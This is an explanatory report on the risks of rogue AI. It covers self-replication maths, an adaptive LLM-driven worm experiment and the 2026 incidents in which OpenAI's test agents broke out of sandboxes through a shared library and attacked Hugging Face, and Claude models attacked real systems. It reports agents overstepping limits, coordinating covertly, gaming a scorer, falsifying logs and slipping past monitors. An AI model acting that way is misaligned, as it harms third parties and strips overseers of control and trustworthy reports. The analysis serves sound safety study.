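| 2 hours | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

Quicker removal lowers n and patching lowers s. Because n and s are multiplied together, defenders can combine measures that would each be too weak alone. R is 8 if they remove copies within a day but leave every machine vulnerable, and also if they patch nine machines in ten but take 10 days to remove a copy. If they do both, R falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out.

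The table favours defenders in one respect, since an agent that quickly recognised a patched machine wouldn't spend an hour on it. But the 10-day figure describes intrusions in general, and many intruders try to avoid detection. A copy of a language model is harder to hide, except perhaps at a company that works with AI, because it arrives as a very large file and then keeps a GPU busy. Once defenders had found one copy, they would know better what to look for, and later copies might not last as long.

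R is an average, so luck matters when there are few copies. A copy that gets three attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, has an R of 1, but all three attempts fail in about 30 percent of cases. A lone escaped agent could therefore easily fail to spread, but luck would matter much less if a criminal launched several hundred copies at once.

### A worm on a test network

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms such as WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, exploited a fixed set of weaknesses, and people could stop them by patching those weaknesses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office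 computers and smaller connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without helping the worm.

In an average run, the worm correctly identified about 31 weaknesses, took full control of 23 machines and started working copies of itself on 20, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

Single attempts often failed. The agent gained full control in 44 percent of its attempts, and when it had control it started a copy 88 percent of the time, so s was at most 39 percent, close to the small Qwen's rate in Palisade's test. Repeated attempts made up for these failures, because different copies kept returning to a difficult machine until one of them got in. Nobody was removing the copies, so only the length of the experiment limited n.

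Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their test setup helped the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or a program to detect intruders. The worm also had ready-made tools for installing its copies, because the model kept making mistakes at that stage. But the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. The model was also fairly small and dated from 2025. Most of its failed break-ins were due to coding errors, which newer models should make less often.

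In the main runs, new copies of the worm also did not have to set up the language model themselves, because the researchers ran it on a shared pool of GPUs to save equipment. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm also set up the model in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that using the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster in the main runs.

The number of copies rose at a roughly steady rate, then slowed once only the difficult machines remained. If each copy had gone on making several more, the number should have grown faster and faster. A network of 33 machines is probably too small to show which pattern would hold on a large one.

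The agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three further machines, using public information about weaknesses disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. This is the most worrying result for defenders. Patching lowers s only if people do it before the attack, and many organisations are slow. The patch that would have stopped WannaCry had been available for months before it spread. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own system to find and fix weaknesses, and dividing networks so that an infected machine can reach fewer others.

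People designed and started this attack, so it is no evidence that a model would try to spread on its own. It is better evidence for the mixed case, in which a criminal releases something he couldn't shut down, because the copies don't depend on him or on any company's service.

### Chips and money

The worm's model ran on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The experiment used two types of GPU, and Guan and colleagues say both belong to classes that have shipped in the millions over the past four years. The most capable models need far more hardware. Air and colleagues expect that running one outside its developer's data centres could take specialised infrastructure.

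| Requirement | Small open model | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free to download | On the developer's guarded servers |
| Hardware for one copy | One data-centre GPU, and perhaps a high-end gaming card | Substantially more, possibly specialised |
| Rent for one copy | $1–2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B | Likely to be much higher |
| Success in Palisade's test | 33% for Qwen3.6-27B | 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, copying another model's weights |

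Renting GPUs is affordable for a small group of copies but a serious obstacle for a large one. Each copy of the small Qwen would cost $1 to $2 an hour to run, so a thousand copies would cost about $9 million to $18 million a year, which a successful criminal gang could perhaps pay. A million copies would cost $9 billion to $18 billion. Each copy of the larger Qwen needs a pair of more powerful GPUs, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $44 million to $70 million a year. Agents acting for themselves would have to earn or steal this money and then find cloud companies willing to take it.

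Stealing computing power avoids the cost of renting it. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, on how an AI swarm differs from an ordinary botnet, a large group of hijacked computers under common control. A botnet costs its owner little to keep going, but a swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the attackers use a commercial model, the company can watch them and cut them off, and if they use an open one, they have to pay for computing.

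Guan and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their worm is designed to run its model on captured machines, so that another infection costs the attacker nothing. Not every infected machine needs a GPU, because a copy on a weak machine can use a model running on a stronger one. Only 5 of the 33 machines in their network were meant to represent machines with GPUs.

The worm weakens Lee's argument, because an attacker who steals computing power doesn't pay for it. But the copies would still depend on a limited number of expensive machines, whose owners have good reason to notice unauthorised use. Guan and colleagues point out that the worm has no single centre that defenders could shut down, because its copies can switch from one captured model to another. Even so, finding the infected machines with GPUs would take much less time than finding every infected machine.

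For now, the models that are easiest to run elsewhere are not the ones best able to break into well-defended networks, but small models are improving. In Palisade's test, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31. These numbers are too small to prove much by themselves, but Claude's results moved in the same direction. Both 35-billion-weight models, and the 27-billion-weight Qwen, are below the 40 billion weights that the research group Epoch AI treats as the most a top gaming card can run. If models of that size learn to attack defended machines, the shortage of data-centre GPUs will offer much less protection.

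### A swarm across the internet

Amodei's warning about a swarm assumes that AI will soon have the necessary skill. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes at length, he listed the break-in at Hugging Face as his second concern. He wrote that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be only 6 to 12 months away and could seize "the entire internet" by building a botnet that people could not easily remove.

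This is a claim about what AI could do by some date between March and September 2027, not a forecast that a takeover will happen. Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails".

Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched", telling Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get "from the concept to reality". Sabin also found few specifics in Amodei's account, and noted that the agents at Hugging Face had been taking a hacking test with some of their safety filters turned off.

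Notch has a point. For the scenario to work, the swarm would have to find enough GPUs and keep R above 1 while companies and governments worldwide were trying to remove it. A break-in at one company is little evidence that it could do either, though that doesn't mean either is impossible. Palisade and the Toronto group have demonstrated several of the steps on undefended machines, but we don't yet know how often those steps would succeed against competent defenders.

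Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives more detailed reasons for doubt in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*. The internet runs on millions of routers from different makers, with different operating systems, and "that diversity is a defense," he says. It was an excellent defence against worms with a fixed set of attacks, but it may be weaker against a worm that adapts. The Toronto worm spread across Linux, Windows and small connected devices, although it had more trouble with some of its Windows targets. Misra's other argument is harder to answer. The internet has no central switch for an attacker to seize, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part.

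John Thickstun of Cornell University stresses the shortage of advanced chips and thinks agents would need human help to get many more. That fits the rent estimates above, but a swarm that could steal time on other people's GPUs would not need human help for every chip.

The disagreement is partly about what taking over the internet would mean. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify thinks seizing all of it would be nearly impossible, and asks what "take over" means in practice. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, says agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Amodei's claim about "the entire internet" is therefore the least plausible part of his warning, but his estimate of the damage does not depend on it.

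### Could people reverse the spread?

Current models run in several data centres at once, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out. A system trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could use, and stopping it might then require shutting down the internet or large parts of it.

Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at the think tank RAND, examined that possibility in a November 2025 study. He looked at three drastic measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The first was to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics below. The others were to shut down the internet everywhere and to release "tool AI", built for a narrow job, against the rogue system. Vermeer told Vox that people put forward such "wild options" as though they were viable.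 According to Vox, their chances of success are mixed and the collateral damage would be significant.

The pulse would be the most destructive. In 1962 an American nuclear test high above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also damage the hospitals and waterworks around them.

Shutting down the internet would stop copies from reaching new machines while it lasted, but it wouldn't remove existing copies. They could start spreading again once connections returned, unless people had cleaned the machines first. The shutdown would also stop payments and much else. Hinton's examples of an AI Chernobyl included a week without a working financial system, which is roughly what a worldwide shutdown would cause. A shutdown could be worth doing only if the alternative were much worse.

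Tool AI might do the least damage, since in principle it could leave ordinary programs alone. But governments would have to release a second autonomous system onto other people's computers when nobody could control the first.

Any measure that works only once has the same weakness. Suppose a government destroys 99.9 percent of a million copies. A thousand survive, and if R is still 2, there will be a million again after 10 generations. To end the outbreak, defenders have to keep R below 1 until the last copy is gone.

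Less dramatic measures are better suited to that. Cloud companies can close suspicious accounts, owners can wipe and patch infected machines, and chip makers can vet buyers of new GPUs more carefully. Vermeer's study left out localised responses, so its bleak results don't apply to an outbreak that people catch early. The defenders might also gain an advantage over time, because the copies would be running on ageing chips while newer and better ones went to owners who guarded them. But copies of a small model could go unnoticed on a few neglected machines for years, and it would be hard to confirm that every copy was gone.

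A response can't start until somebody knows what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistook the agents' attack for a foreign one might retaliate against an innocent country.

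People can just as easily mistake ordinary failures for rogue AI. In November 2026, after disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a technology contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. He also said he was 98 percent certain the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the aviation problem to a router installation, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity. In a real outbreak, officials would first have to rule out explanations like these. If each copy tried to spread once an hour, every day of delay would give it another 24 chances.

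## Have AI systems defeated safeguards in practice?

Researchers ran the copying and worm experiments on machines they had set up for the purpose. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. By then, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of several other organisations, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

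The Hugging Face attack, which Hinton likened to Three Mile Island, is the best documented of these cases. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on 26 August. For the METR report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

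### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI uses to assess how dangerous a model's skills could be. In each exercise, an agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, the agents could use only that weakness and would fail if they got the flag any other way.

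Many of the exercises had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness, and in OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model. The unsolvable exercises were included unintentionally, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether an attacker could exploit a particular weakness.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

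OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran the test without several of the safeguards its public products have.

| Safeguard | State during the test |
|---|---|
| A separate sandbox for each agent | In place, but agents broke out |
| Block on internet access | In place, but agents got round it through a shared software library |
| Separation between agents | Intended, but the shared library let agents leave one another notes |
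| Filters against dangerous hacking requests | Switched off |
| Standing instructions to stay within bounds | Lighter than in public products |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not in use |
| Automatic monitoring of written reasoning | Mostly limited to other work |
| Security alarms | Working; they went off on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

The agents therefore defeated the measures meant to isolate them, partly by finding flaws nobody had known about. They didn't defeat the filters, which never obstructed them. The alarms worked, but OpenAI's staff did not act on them in time.

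### Two months of warnings

The trouble began during training, while agents were doing ordinary office and research work. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open without internet access. To get online, it tried and failed to break into the shared software library, one of the few services it could reach. On 12 May another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the library saying "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the library became a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the library. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden connections.

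On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the library, and an alarm went off the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the library as a message board and as a route to other machines, but advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the library. Investigators found an administrator account that no person had authorised. OpenAI took the library offline, replaced it, closed the known holes and told the manufacturer about the flaw, but the incident managers hadn't understood the significance of the message board. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight (UTC) agents were on the internet again.

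Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act is harder to excuse, because on 27 June people at OpenAI understood roughly what the agents were doing and treated it as a tolerable side effect of the test. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

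### How 700 agents joined in

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt library, and later used it to ask for ideas. Within a few hours of its first message, more than 50 agents had found this message board. "We've found other agents!" one wrote. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Almost immediately, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive one.

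OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But when METR had AI tools classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These goals often overlapped, and METR didn't check the classifications in detail. Both are forms of reward hacking, but studying the scorer is more worrying because automated scorers also guide training.

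On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted private information from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own tasks to join in. About 700 agents took part, with a few coordinating the work.

That is a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Yet METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 percent of them joined the attack. The agents that found the board weren't typical, since most had impossible exercises, but the high rate still suggests that contact with the others made a big difference. One researcher told METR that agents trained to collaborate may have taken requests on the board as instructions, though METR didn't investigate this.

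The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. One agent, however, judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using its stolen access but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Such scruples rarely had much effect. METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but found none that did.

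At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records showed an interest in falsifying the log of their own actions. About 7 percent inserted false results, apparently as small trials. The deception was aimed at the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of hiding from people, such as a harmless-sounding description on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because there were more than a thousand, most of them extremely long. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR isn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had misled it.

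### Damage and discovery

The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running a command on Hugging Face's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. Along the way, they used an exposed account at a company that OpenAI does not name and took over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the break-in, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

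Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected, still unaware that its agents were responsible. It found out because of a separate attack on 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alarm. The staff who investigated found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. On 20 July, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, the company confirmed that its intruders had taken the same details.

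### Break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents it found, and a later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth, from January. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. The prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, so it had no barrier to break through. In the three incidents first reported, Claude used basic techniques to get into poorly protected systems at real organisations.

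Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real in all four runs, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It first had to register an account, which required an email address, and at one point it tried to find money to pay for a phone number. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it realised the target was real.

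| Case | Barrier to the internet | Damage outside the test | Who noticed, and when | Did the agents stop of their own accord? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents (July) | In place, but agents broke through | Control of groups of machines at Hugging Face; private code and data taken | Hugging Face within about two days, OpenAI after nine | No, apart from a few individuals |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Missing by mistake | Login details and user data taken, records deleted | Anthropic, on 24 July | No |
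| Claude Mythos 5 | Missing by mistake | Malicious software ran on 15 systems; access to a security firm's database | PyPI removed the software after about an hour; Anthropic found the case on 24 July | No |
| Anthropic's research model | Missing by mistake | Break-in at one company | Anthropic, on 24 July | Yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Missing by mistake | Break-ins at third parties | Anthropic, in August | It had tried to abandon the task and could not |

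On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test at the institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this time the access did not result from a configuration error. As in the other cases, the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

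### Copies, shutdown and correction

There is no evidence that any of the agents at OpenAI or Anthropic copied its own weights. Anthropic says that Claude did not do so in the first three incidents. OpenAI reports that its agents took login details, code and data.

There is also no sign that an agent kept running after someone turned it off. At about 01:30 (UTC) on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which. The attack lost most of its momentum after they stopped.

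The agents' work remained after they had stopped running. The agent that started the message board had written up its findings for a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software library, and used them to regain administrator control. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. This was not self-replication, because OpenAI launched every new agent. But turning off a group of agents may not end the problem if the developer then starts new ones in the same place.

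Several agents agreed to end or risk their own runs. The group wanted to learn about the scorer, which ran only after an agent had finished, so it asked for volunteers to finish early. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, and its transcript ends right afterwards. This behavior is hard to reconcile with an instinct for self-preservation. It fits instrumental convergence better, since many of these agents had concluded that their runs could no longer succeed.

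No agent appears to have refused an order from OpenAI to stop. When Hugging Face withdrew the agents' access, the remaining agents that METR quotes noted that their login details no longer worked, and waited or told the board. New agents got round OpenAI's repairs to the library within two days, but nobody had told them what the repairs were for. The episode was still a loss of control, because OpenAI couldn't stop an attack that it didn't know about.

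OpenAI took time to find every copy of the model, even after it knew about the problem. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

Anthropic at first blamed the tests, describing its incidents in July as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Claude had orders to break into something, a false assurance that it was offline, and no list of permitted targets. Security exercises are often made to look realistic, so a realistic target didn't prove that anything was wrong. Much of this also applies to OpenAI, which told its agents to hack, gave many of them impossible exercises, and left them a shared library they could use to find one another.

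Anthropic has since abandoned much of that explanation. Its researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. They also showed single pieces of the evidence to separate instances of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It admits that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

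The most encouraging original finding, that a research model stopped when it realised its target was real, also looks weaker now, because the model went on attacking in most of the reruns. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but might have done little to stop Mythos 5.

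OpenAI's agents had clearer limits from the start, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. This kind of behaviour also predates the hacking test. The agents in May were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file, and nobody had asked them to break into anything. OpenAI found a similar case when it reviewed its training records. An agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine to change it, and the training process rewarded the agent. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

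OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

People who blame the tests can still point out that the misbehaviour was narrow. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some tampered with records, but they did so to pass an exam. METR's investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

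The missing safeguards also made a large difference. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the software and standing instructions from its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, only about seven would have attacked. Seven might still have got in, because single agents made some of the crucial discoveries, but they could hardly have done as much.

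These cases are better evidence of propensity than most laboratory tests, because no researcher designed them to provoke bad behaviour. They fit the pattern in *Instrumental Choices*, where agents broke clear rules most often when they had no permitted way to finish. The early version of Opus 4.6 seems to have tried to abandon its task, and it broke into other systems only after that failed.

Anthropic has tested later models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear whether they would behave as badly on the real internet.

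The complaint that developers learned of the attacks too late is harder to answer, because no developer caught any of the break-ins in the table while it was happening. A fault in the test can explain how Claude got onto the internet in January, but not why Anthropic took until August to find out. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed that case. Its second covered 481 million, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found nothing else as serious. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

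The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by outsiders. It has signed an initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic to examine all four Claude incidents.

### Monitoring what models write

Most of the evidence about these agents' motives comes from their written reasoning. OpenAI's agents openly discussed there how to falsify the log of their actions, even though a scorer with the full record could have read the discussion too. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility is that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, so the models have had little reason to learn to hide things in it.

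OpenAI is now extending automatic monitoring of reasoning and actions to training runs and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It says this system would have alerted them more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But those agents wrote their plans down, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. If agents based on Astra repeated the July attack, they might be harder to spot early, and investigators would have less evidence afterwards.

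A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads all of it. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written so often that it was in a simulation that the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that check a model's actions should also work better than reasoning monitors when a model writes down less of its reasoning, provided that somebody responds to their alerts. A monitor of this kind raised the alarm at OpenAI on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue.

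## How likely is a disaster, and why do sceptics doubt it?

The break-ins of 2026 did limited damage, so any claim that much worse will follow is a forecast. Published forecasts run from almost zero to near certainty, partly because they cover different outcomes, from a disaster that a country could recover from, which is what Hinton means by an AI Chernobyl, to human extinction. People in the industry often use the informal term "p(doom)" for either probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

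### Forecasts of a recoverable disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict, has asked the question closest to Hinton's. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

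Experts and superforecasters agreed that, if such an event happens at all, it has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For the experts, that means an overall chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31 percent by 2035. Both figures are far below what Hinton and many industry insiders expect within about a year. The survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the same people might give higher numbers now.

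The threshold of fifty deaths is low for a technology that helps to run vehicles and weapons, but the $100 billion threshold is very high. Chernobyl, with 31 deaths counted by the time of the Vienna meeting, would have qualified only because of its cost. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A good part of the 62 percent therefore reflects disasters that don't involve a system escaping its makers.

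The institute asked separately about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' answers depended heavily on the pace of AI progress they were told to assume up to 2030.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

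Even with rapid progress, the experts considered the smaller disaster about 12 times as likely by 2050 as the larger one.

Another group of experts was much gloomier about the near future. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in damage, or did civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as privacy. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that for 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10 percent, assuming nobody takes extra precautions. The highest figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* are 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities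 and 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower, but it could hardly be below 21.5 percent, the estimate for the most likely risk. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about 16 percent, even though their question covered a slightly longer period and required only 50 deaths. Part of the gap comes from the intangible harms, and part from the use of averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the MIT figures, gives another possible reason. The experts estimated only the risks in their own field, and they may overrate dangers they have spent years studying.

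Whichever survey is closer to the truth, the estimates are high by the standards of other industries. Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

### Forecasts of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is how likely it is that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in December 2024, although AI Impacts did not publish the later result until September 2026. The table lists these answers alongside some individual estimates.

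| Who | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
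| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | None given | 99.99% |

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the estimates by Hubinger, Irving and Williams and includes the conditions attached to them, which people tend to drop when they repeat the numbers. For example, the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which is less than half as long.

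Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, also avoids numbers, but he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

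The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and dozens of governments support, describes the range of expert opinion in words. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. According to Axios, the 2026 edition found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That edition came out in February, before the summer's break-ins, but they wouldn't contradict its finding, because OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the damage.

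### Who answers, and what they are asked

The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys disagree widely about the risk. In 2023, the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median was 5 percent. Many of the researchers see almost no danger, but a minority see a great deal, and their answers pull the mean up to 16.2 percent.

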